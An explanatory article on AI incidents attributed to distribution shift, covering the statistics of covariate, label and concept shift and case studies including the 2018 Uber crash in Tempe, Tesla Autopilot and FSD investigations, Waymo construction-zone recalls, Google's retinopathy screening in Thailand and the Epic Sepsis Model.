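# AI incidents attributed to distribution shift

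## What distribution shift is and how it leads to an incident

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to build a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. The system learns a rule from examples, each pairing an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, with the correct answer. That rule can work well on new inputs that resemble the examples but fail on inputs that don't. Medical papers usually call this dataset shift. Engineers call it drift when it builds up over time at a site that already runs the system.

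Researchers and commentators have connected some well-known failures with distribution shift. One is the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. Others involve the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital alarm for a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed poorly when outsiders tested it, and a Michigan hospital switched it off in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Whether the shift explains a failure or only accompanied it depends on what changed and what the system relied on.

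### Why a good test score says little about other conditions

The standard check on a model is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure the error on the part set aside. This catches a model that has memorised its examples. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) explains that the check cannot detect distribution shift, because a random split gives two samples of the same population.

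One example is a 2017 contest with a million-dollar prize, in which competitors predicted from a chest scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. People had to meet several criteria to be included in the dataset, such as being a smoker and not having had pneumonia recently. A winning model could score very well on the held-out scans and still misclassify pneumonia as cancer in an ordinary hospital, because neither the training data nor the test data included patients with recent pneumonia.

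The gap can be large even when the score on held-out data is close to perfect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports on classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. One representative classifier had an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out data from the same sources as its training data, but 0.912 on datasets kept entirely out of training. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The classifier's chance of misranking a pair therefore rose roughly thirtyfold, from 0.3% to 8.8%.

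External validation tests a model on data from places or people whose data were not used to build it. It is a better check, but Dockès and colleagues warn against treating it as proof. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, even independently collected datasets will all include too few of them.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for the input and y for the correct answer. P is the distribution in development and Q the distribution in use. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found a literature in which different authors had different names for the same idea, and proposed a single definition. Shift is present whenever

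P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y)

that is, whenever some combination of input and answer is more or less common in use than it was in development. The joint distribution P(x, y) splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it: P(y | x) P(x), or P(x | y) P(y). Here P(y | x) means the probability of the answer y given the input x. The named types of shift each change one factor and hold the other fixed.

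In *covariate shift* the inputs change, but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same:

P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks unlike anything in the training set. According to Dockès and colleagues, a flexible model that has captured the true relation across the whole range of inputs may still work after the shift, while a simpler one that fitted only the part of the range with the most training data goes wrong elsewhere. A standard remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the inputs common in use, but weighting cannot add women to a heart-failure dataset that contains only men.

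In *label shift* the frequency of the outcomes changes, but each outcome looks as it did before:

P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x | y) = Q(x | y)

Influenza is far more common in January than in July, but its symptoms are much the same in both months. This is an example of label shift, in which the frequency of a disease changes but its symptoms do not. Label shift is the natural assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, and its effect is easy to underestimate.

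A model might have a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of patients who have a disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of patients without the disease unflagged. Clinicians who receive an alert care more about the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Developers might test the model where 10% of patients have the disease, and a hospital might then use it where 2% do.

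| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

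The model is unchanged in the right-hand column. Its sensitivity and specificity stay the same because sensitivity is measured only on sick patients and specificity only on well ones, and neither group looks different. AUROC stays the same for the same reason. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would therefore find nothing wrong, even though its staff went from about one false alert per correct alert to about six.

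If the new prevalence is known, Bayes' rule can correct the model's stated probabilities without retraining. The odds of disease for a flagged patient were 80 to 90. Multiplying them by the ratio of the new background odds (2 to 98) to the old (10 to 90) gives 16 to 98, which is the 14% in the table. The correction makes the probability accurate, but the alerts are no more informative than before. Raising their accuracy again can mean issuing fewer of them. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that may decline to answer when unsure. Under old settings, precision (the share of answers given that were right) fell to 0.753 when requests outside the system's scope made up 30% of traffic. Exact reweighting brought it back to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

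In *concept shift* the relation between input and correct answer changes, so that the same input now calls for a different output:

P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x), while P(x) = Q(x)

The common word for a soft drink varies across the United States, so a translation system that names the drink correctly in one region gets it wrong in another. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example, in which hazy patches on a chest X-ray that would once have been labeled bacterial pneumonia might indicate COVID-19 after 2020.

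Concept shift is the hardest of these to notice. If the inputs look the same as before, monitoring them won't reveal it, and someone has to collect new correct answers. Even those may not be enough to fix the system. In *Available Guardrails*, recalibrating with new answers repaired a mild concept shift, but roughly halved the share of cases the system would handle. When the shift was twice as severe, the recalibrated system declined to answer any cases.

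In real deployments, both factors can change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set this case aside because they considered it rarer and, in 2012, impossible to solve. It seems unlikely to be rare for systems that move between institutions, since a new hospital can easily have both different patients and different record-keeping.

### Where the differences come from

Formulas describe what changed in the data, but not where a hospital should look for the source of the change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, groups the practical sources into technology, population and setting, and behaviour. Its supplement collects measured examples from other studies.

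As an example of a change in technology, they cite insurance claims from more than 18 million US adults around the time the health system moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the codes that record diagnoses. In one in six diagnostic categories, the recorded frequency abruptly rose or fell by more than 20%. Diseases do not spread or recede that suddenly, so the jumps came from the new coding, which changed the data any model would receive.

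A model that forecasts outcomes for patients with rheumatoid arthritis is an example of a shift in population and setting. Its developers built it on records from a university hospital, where its AUROC was 0.91. At a public safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay, its AUROC was 0.74. A change in how often the outcomes occur would not by itself cause this drop, because AUROC does not depend on that frequency. Something about the patients, their records or their treatment must have differed too.

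Financial incentives can also change data by changing how people behave. When the US agency that runs Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold and recorded sepsis on admission rose 3.8-fold, almost immediately. The reported death rate among these patients fell, which suggests that hospitals had begun to give the diagnosis to milder cases. A model trained on the earlier records would reflect an older working definition of sepsis than the one used on the wards.

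Finlayson and colleagues use "dataset shift" more narrowly than Moreno-Torres and colleagues do, to mean that a system "underperforms because of a mismatch" between the two sets of data. This definition includes both the failure and its cause. The statistical definition is better suited to studying incidents because it describes only the data, so a shift can be identified without assuming that it caused the harm.

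### From a wrong output to an incident

A distribution shift can cause an error only if it changes something the model relies on. For example, doctors tend to draw on the skin around lesions they already suspect, so surgical ink is correlated with cancer in a set of training photographs, and a model that relies on ink will score well. Finlayson and colleagues describe a test of a commercial melanoma classifier on the same lesions before and after marking, in which specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the marker. In a clinic whose staff mark lesions more freely, a model that relies on ink would raise false alarms about harmless moles. Whether a patient then has a mole removed unnecessarily depends on who reads the result and what they do next.

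This is a robustness failure, in which a system loses competence when conditions differ from those it was developed in. It is a different failure when a system stays fully competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

The word "incident" needs a definition too, because several well-studied failures have no documented victim. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, supplies the most developed one. An AI incident, in the wording of Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of these sorts:

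- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and near misses count as hazards. For example, if a diagnostic model misses cases in a trial but a doctor catches every one, that is a hazard. An incident that kills someone is a "serious" incident, so the Tempe crash qualifies.

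Other authors define "incident" differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Public lists of incidents also lean towards dramatic events. The OECD's monitor uses news reports, which its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says probably cover only a subset of what happens. A model that misses sick patients, for example, is unlikely to make the news until someone studies it.

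### Four questions for each case

Anyone who wants to blame distribution shift for a particular failure has four questions to answer:

1. What conditions did the developers build and test the system for?
2. What differed in use?
3. What evidence shows that the difference caused the error?
4. What let the error reach a person?

Documents can often establish what the developers planned for and what the system encountered, but there is much less evidence of what caused the failure. A change in the data shortly before the failure is not enough to show that the change caused it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. The paper adds that the same change in the data can come from a new population or from a fault in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs.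 A new population might require a different model, while a fault requires repairing the pipeline.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop in performance into parts, using inputs with known correct answers from both settings. The method compares the model's errors in the two settings on the kinds of input that occur in both. Extra error on those inputs suggests that the relation between input and answer has changed, while the rest of the drop suggests that the mix of inputs has changed. The method needs a sample of cases from each setting, so an investigator can't apply it to a single crash alone.

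The most convincing evidence comes from changing one thing and keeping the rest the same, as the ink test did. Finlayson and colleagues cite a similarly convincing case. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly performed worse when the hospital replaced its data-management software, because the new software recorded the same measurements in a slightly different form. The model worked with both products after researchers adjusted its inputs for the difference.

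A rival explanation to rule out is underspecification, which means that the training data and procedure don't fully determine how a model behaves in new conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models on the same data by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that initializes the randomness in training). The models scored equally well on held-out data, but their results differed on tests that probed other conditions. D'Amour and colleagues regard this as a separate kind of failure from a mismatch between training and use. It complicates any verdict about a single product, because the new conditions exposed the weakness but another model trained the same way might have coped with them.

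*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists several ways a system can be involved in an incident. It may be the direct cause or a contributing factor, or it may fail to act when it should. People may rely on it too heavily or misuse it, and its developers, operators or users may make mistakes. More than one of these can apply to the same incident, so finding human error does not rule out distribution shift, or the reverse. Anyone who files a report using the proposed form must state how the system relates to the incident. A link to the training data is optional, and none of the form's 29 criteria directly covers whether conditions in use differed from those in development.

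## Driving systems in scenes they did not handle

Automated cars log what their software computes, so investigators can sometimes trace an error to the second it began. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, in Tempe, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across a multi-lane road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, used Uber's logged data to reconstruct the crash.

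### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car had cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Its software used them to detect objects, label them (as vehicles, bicycles or pedestrians, for example) and predict their paths. The software based each prediction partly on the object's past positions, called its tracking history, and partly on a goal tied to its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

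The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the labels and predictions changed:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
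| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman almost six seconds before impact, but the software discarded her tracking history each time it relabeled her. It kept losing the few successive positions that would have shown she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or, when a label lasted long enough, travel along the next lane like traffic. With 1.5 seconds left before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction in which she was walking.

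Even when the software correctly labeled people as pedestrians, it assigned them no goal if they were away from a crosswalk. It could still project their path from their speed, provided the label did not change. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for emergencies, called action suppression, during which the system held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres without the delay. After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer prevent it,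 so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

### Whether the car could have stopped

Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. From 45 mph, or 20.1 m/s, the shortest stop within those limits works out as follows:

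- Time to reach full braking: 7 / 5 = 1.4 s
- Distance covered in that time: 20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 = 25.9 m
- Speed when full braking begins: 20.1 − (5 × 1.4²) / 2 = 15.2 m/s
- Distance covered under full braking: 15.2² / (2 × 7) = 16.5 m

The total is about 42 m, which a car at 45 mph covers in 2.1 seconds. Ignoring any processing delay, a correct prediction at 2.6 seconds, when the label first changed to "bicycle", could have been enough. The one-second delay would not have applied, because the software treated a situation as an emergency only when avoiding a crash required exceeding the normal limits.

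At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was too close to stop, about 22 m from the point of impact based on its logged speeds. If it had started braking at once under the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised to 20 m/s³ the limit on how quickly braking could build up. With both changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed of roughly 23 mph. That might have made the injuries less severe, but braking could have prevented the collision only with an earlier and better prediction.

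### How much of Tempe was distribution shift

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and lighting in which it is designed to work. Uber's domain in Tempe covered mapped urban and rural routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The car was operating within these limits. It was on its second loop of an established test route, travelling at 45 mph on a dry road with street lighting.

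An operational design domain covers places and weather but leaves out most of what people do there. People in cities often push bicycles across the road between junctions, but such scenes might still be rare in a training set. One might expect a classifier to give unstable labels to an object unlike its training examples. The NTSB's account does not cover the classifier's training data, so this explanation for the unstable labels is plausible but untested.

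The rules through which unstable labels led to a collision are much better documented. Uber's engineers chose to discard an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, to assign no goal to jaywalkers, and to delay emergency braking. More training images of people with bicycles might have steadied the labels but would not have changed those rules. If the system had kept the tracking history, it might have detected that the pedestrian was crossing even while her label was wrong.

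When the NTSB asked what difference Uber's later changes would have made, the company ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. Uber reported that this version would have correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at about 88 m, which is about twice the distance the car needed to stop. It would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. If the simulation is right, the sensors had gathered enough information to classify her in time, despite the darkness.

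The re-run is weaker evidence about the cause. Uber ran it itself, months after its engineers had learned of the scene, and the new version included changes besides those to prediction and braking. A run that changed only how the system treated tracking history would have shown how much that rule mattered. Uber also said that removing the braking delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

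The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and she looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people supervising a usually reliable system stop watching it closely.

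The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its poor oversight of operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. This removed another chance to catch the mistake. These factors explain why the software's misjudgement of her path went uncorrected, but not why it happened. Distribution shift may account for the unstable labels, while the design rules and the lack of effective supervision account for most of what followed.

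### Tesla crashes into stopped vehicles and crossing trailers

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts speed to the traffic, but the driver must supervise it constantly. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation after several Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes. By June 2022, when it upgraded the investigation (EA22-002), NHTSA had identified 16 crashes into stopped emergency and road-maintenance vehicles.

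All 16 crashes examined in NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) occurred on controlled-access highways. Most of the cars issued a collision warning immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the crashes. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact. Where video was available, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact.

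NHTSA had more detailed data on 11 of the crashes. No driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, though all 11 cars recorded hands on the steering wheel. Nine of the cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the final minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all during the last use of Autopilot. Evidently a driver could satisfy the system's attention check without being ready to brake.

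A stopped fire engine with flashing lights is unusual on a fast road, so distribution shift is a plausible cause of these crashes. Tesla's training data are not public, so outsiders can't check how often such scenes appear in them. Tesla later released software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. This is some evidence for distribution shift because it suggests the company thought recognition could be better, but it doesn't show that poor recognition caused the earlier crashes.

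Radar filtering is another possible explanation. Driver-assistance systems have often ignored radar returns from stationary objects, because signs, bridges and parked cars would otherwise trigger false braking. If Autopilot did this, it could miss a stopped vehicle even if it was a familiar type. NHTSA's published analyses do not establish whether filtering played a part. Filtering is unlikely to explain every case, since Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021 and frontal crashes continued in newer cars.

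Crashes into stopped vehicles are not unique to Tesla. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that all five crashes involved stopped vehicles. A gap in Tesla's data alone is therefore a less compelling explanation, though both companies' data could have the same gap.

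Crossing trailers present a similar problem on highways with cross traffic. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in Florida, at Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a crossing truck's trailer. In both cases the agency cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation. It also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. In another fatal crash on this type of highway, a 2023 Model Y hit a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023.

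These roads were poorly suited to Autopilot's intended use, unlike the highways where the emergency-vehicle crashes happened. Such mismatches were fairly common. In 2022, NHTSA closely examined 106 Tesla crashes of various kinds and found that in about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be using Autopilot in conditions where the owner's manual warned of limitations. In about half, the main factor was a driver who responded too little or too late.

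The case for driver inattention became stronger as NHTSA gathered more data. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, 13 of which were fatal, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where NHTSA could measure this. Across 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

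NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with permissive conditions of use. It also noted that the frontal crashes could begin when Autopilot encountered something it could not detect or respond to. Inattention explains why the driver didn't compensate for that limitation, but the limitation itself could come from unfamiliar data, sensor choice or a deliberate design compromise.

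### The Tesla recall and the visibility investigation

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla treated the problem as one of supervision, changing the software to keep drivers engaged and make it clearer which features were active. NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 because of the recall, and at the same time opened a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate.

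One reason was that cars with the remedy had continued to crash. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 such crashes. It also says that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In a later letter to Tesla, NHTSA said it had run tests with the cabin camera obscured and found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the remedy. The recall query appears to remain open.

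A separate NHTSA investigation concerns how Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision, performs in glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026, by which time the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

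In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that Tesla's FSD did not detect that visibility had worsened, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also describes crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The true number of such crashes may be higher than nine, because limits in how Tesla labeled its data prevented a consistent search for similar crashes.

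Of the Tesla cases, this one fits distribution shift best. Glare changes the camera image, but the correct response to a car ahead stays the same, as in covariate shift. However, more training on foggy or sunlit scenes helps only if the image still contains enough information to find the car. If glare has washed out the car entirely, the system needs another sensor or a reliable way to detect that the camera image is unusable. Tesla estimated that an update to its detection of poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes.

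Tesla may have evidence that could distinguish a training gap from a sensor limit. In its July 2026 *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked the company for tests in reduced visibility from before and after its 2021 move to cameras alone, and for the material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

### Waymo in construction zones

Waymo's taxis have no human driver, so an inattentive supervisor at the wheel cannot explain their mistakes. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones around Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane, according to Waymo's recall filing (The Washington Times, 2026).

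NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why the cars entered construction zones, which could also occur together. The software might fail to recognise the zone, or it might wrongly prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards. Distribution shift could well cause the recognition failure, since temporary closures vary in layout and differ from the normal road. Wrong priorities are a planning error, and could lead a car into a zone it had recognised. Without a breakdown by incident, we can't tell how many of the 13 entries had each cause.

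On June 16, Waymo began updating the software to detect and avoid construction zones, and its cars returned to freeways on June 25, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. State officials said three had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

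Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for places where people direct traffic by hand. Both covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The freeway recall was the second over closed lanes, a little more than five months after the first, which suggests that the June update had not covered every kind of closure the cars would meet.

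Waymo's own safety analyses have found that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. This can be true despite the closed-lane problem covered by the November recall, because closed freeway lanes make up a small part of all driving. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries from that problem, so a comparison of injury crashes would not include the times its cars entered closed lanes, however dangerous those were for road crews.

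## Medical models moved to new clinics and hospitals

A hospital can check a model against thousands of patients whose diagnoses later become known, so investigators have far more evidence than they would after a single crash. Two of the best-studied cases are Google's eye-screening system in Thailand and the Epic Sepsis Model in the United States. Both scored well in earlier tests but performed worse than expected at new sites.

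### Google's first test on Thai patients

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if nobody catches it in time. In 2018, Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of whom worked in Bangkok. A national screening programme, in which staff photograph patients' retinas, reached fewer than half of diabetic patients each year, partly because too few people were trained to grade the photographs.

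Google's system is a neural network that estimates from a photograph how severe the disease is. It also estimates whether the photograph is good enough to grade. If that estimate falls below a set threshold, the system labels the photograph "ungradable" and gives no diagnosis.

*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018) was a large external validation of the system. It used photographs from the programme's archives, taken in all 13 of Thailand's health regions with several makes of camera. For disease serious enough to refer, the system had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the programme's human graders.

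Those results cover 25,326 gradable photographs. The researchers excluded another 4,595, about 15% of the total, because the system, the human grader or both had judged them ungradable. Excluding them is a reasonable way to measure how well the system reads usable photographs, but the results don't show what would happen to patients whose photographs were excluded.

### Rejected photographs in 11 clinics

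*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used the system. Over eight months, the Google team regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces to watch screenings and interview nurses. Before they had the system, nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for an answer. The system could give a result while the patient was still in the clinic.

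However, the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and a blur or dark area could hide features the system needed. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected photograph, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures.

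The system processed the photographs on remote servers, so slow internet connections added delays. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only 10 people in the first two hours. Distribution shift did not cause these delays, because perfect photographs would have taken just as long to upload.

Distribution shift probably did contribute to the rejections. In the archive test, the system rejected at most 15% of photographs, a figure that includes those only a human rejected. If the threshold was the same in both studies, photographs in the clinics were worse. The difference was not large, though, and the plan for the archive test had allowed for 20% of images to be ungradable. A bigger change was that a rejection in the clinics meant another journey for the patient, whereas in the archive test it only removed a photograph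 from the analysis.

As a rough illustration, suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients with one photograph each, and the system rejects 200 of the photographs. The planners of the archive test expected about 6% of patients to have sight-threatening disease. If patients with rejected photographs are as likely as others to have it, about 12 of the 200 do and 188 do not. Among the other 800 patients, a specificity of 96% would produce at most 32 false alarms. Sending everyone with a rejected photograph to a specialist would cause far more unnecessary trips than the false alarms would. The number of unnecessary trips might be lower than 188, because some conditions that spoil a photograph also need a specialist.

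Accepting more photographs would reduce the trips but risk missing disease. Some evidence suggests that the system's standard was reasonable. In the archive test, specialists reviewed a sample of photographs where the system and the human grader disagreed about whether retinopathy was gradable. The specialists agreed with the system 71.5% of the time, according to Raumviboonsuk and colleagues.

Rejecting poor photographs protects against only one kind of unfamiliar input. A sharp photograph of an eye with a rare disease could pass the quality check, and the system could still misread it.

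Google responded by changing the study's referral rule so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs alongside the patient's records before deciding whether a visit was necessary. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, wrote that this reduced unnecessary travel and missed work. She also argued that developers need to train such systems to handle differences in lighting, which would address the shift itself. The new rule could help patients without any change to the model.

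A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, where the system gave its readings and referral advice in real time. The study concluded that the system could detect the disease about as well as retina specialists. It excluded people already diagnosed with severe retinopathy and people whose eyes staff could not photograph at all, but the result is still evidence that the system did not routinely misread photographs from Thai clinics. The benefit to patients is less clear. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, says it is not yet known whether immediate results make patients more likely to attend a referral or whether the system makes better use of staff.

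### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model had no equivalent of the "ungradable" label for unfamiliar patients. Epic Systems, which sells the electronic record software that many US hospitals use, released the first version in 2018. The model calculates a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

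*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The data ended in October 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain the results. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It still issued alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

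Staff may stop responding to alerts that are usually wrong. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to workload.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the Michigan study. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, did not think Epic had made an error. He said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

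### Two explanations besides the new hospital

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Epic's figures and the Michigan team's 0.63 therefore come from different hospitals and use different definitions of sepsis.

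In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of Epic's model against three standard definitions of sepsis. They used the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, for each definition. AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition, so changing the definition alone moved AUROC by as much as 0.09. The gap between Michigan's result and the bottom of Epic's range was larger, at 0.13.

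Another clue is that Cull and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.83 for the original model when they identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. That matches the top of Epic's range, although the hospital was different too.

A new definition of sepsis formally counts as concept shift, since the same patient record can now have a different correct label. But the new definition would probably also have lowered the model's score at Epic's three development sites. Researchers could separate the effect of the definition from the effect of moving to a new hospital by applying Michigan's definition to the records from those sites.

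The model's inputs are another possible explanation. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score could rise after a doctor had already suspected an infection and ordered antibiotics. This could make the model's predictions look better than they were. To test the model without this advantage, Kamran and colleagues kept only the scores from before treatment. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, according to Dutta and colleagues.

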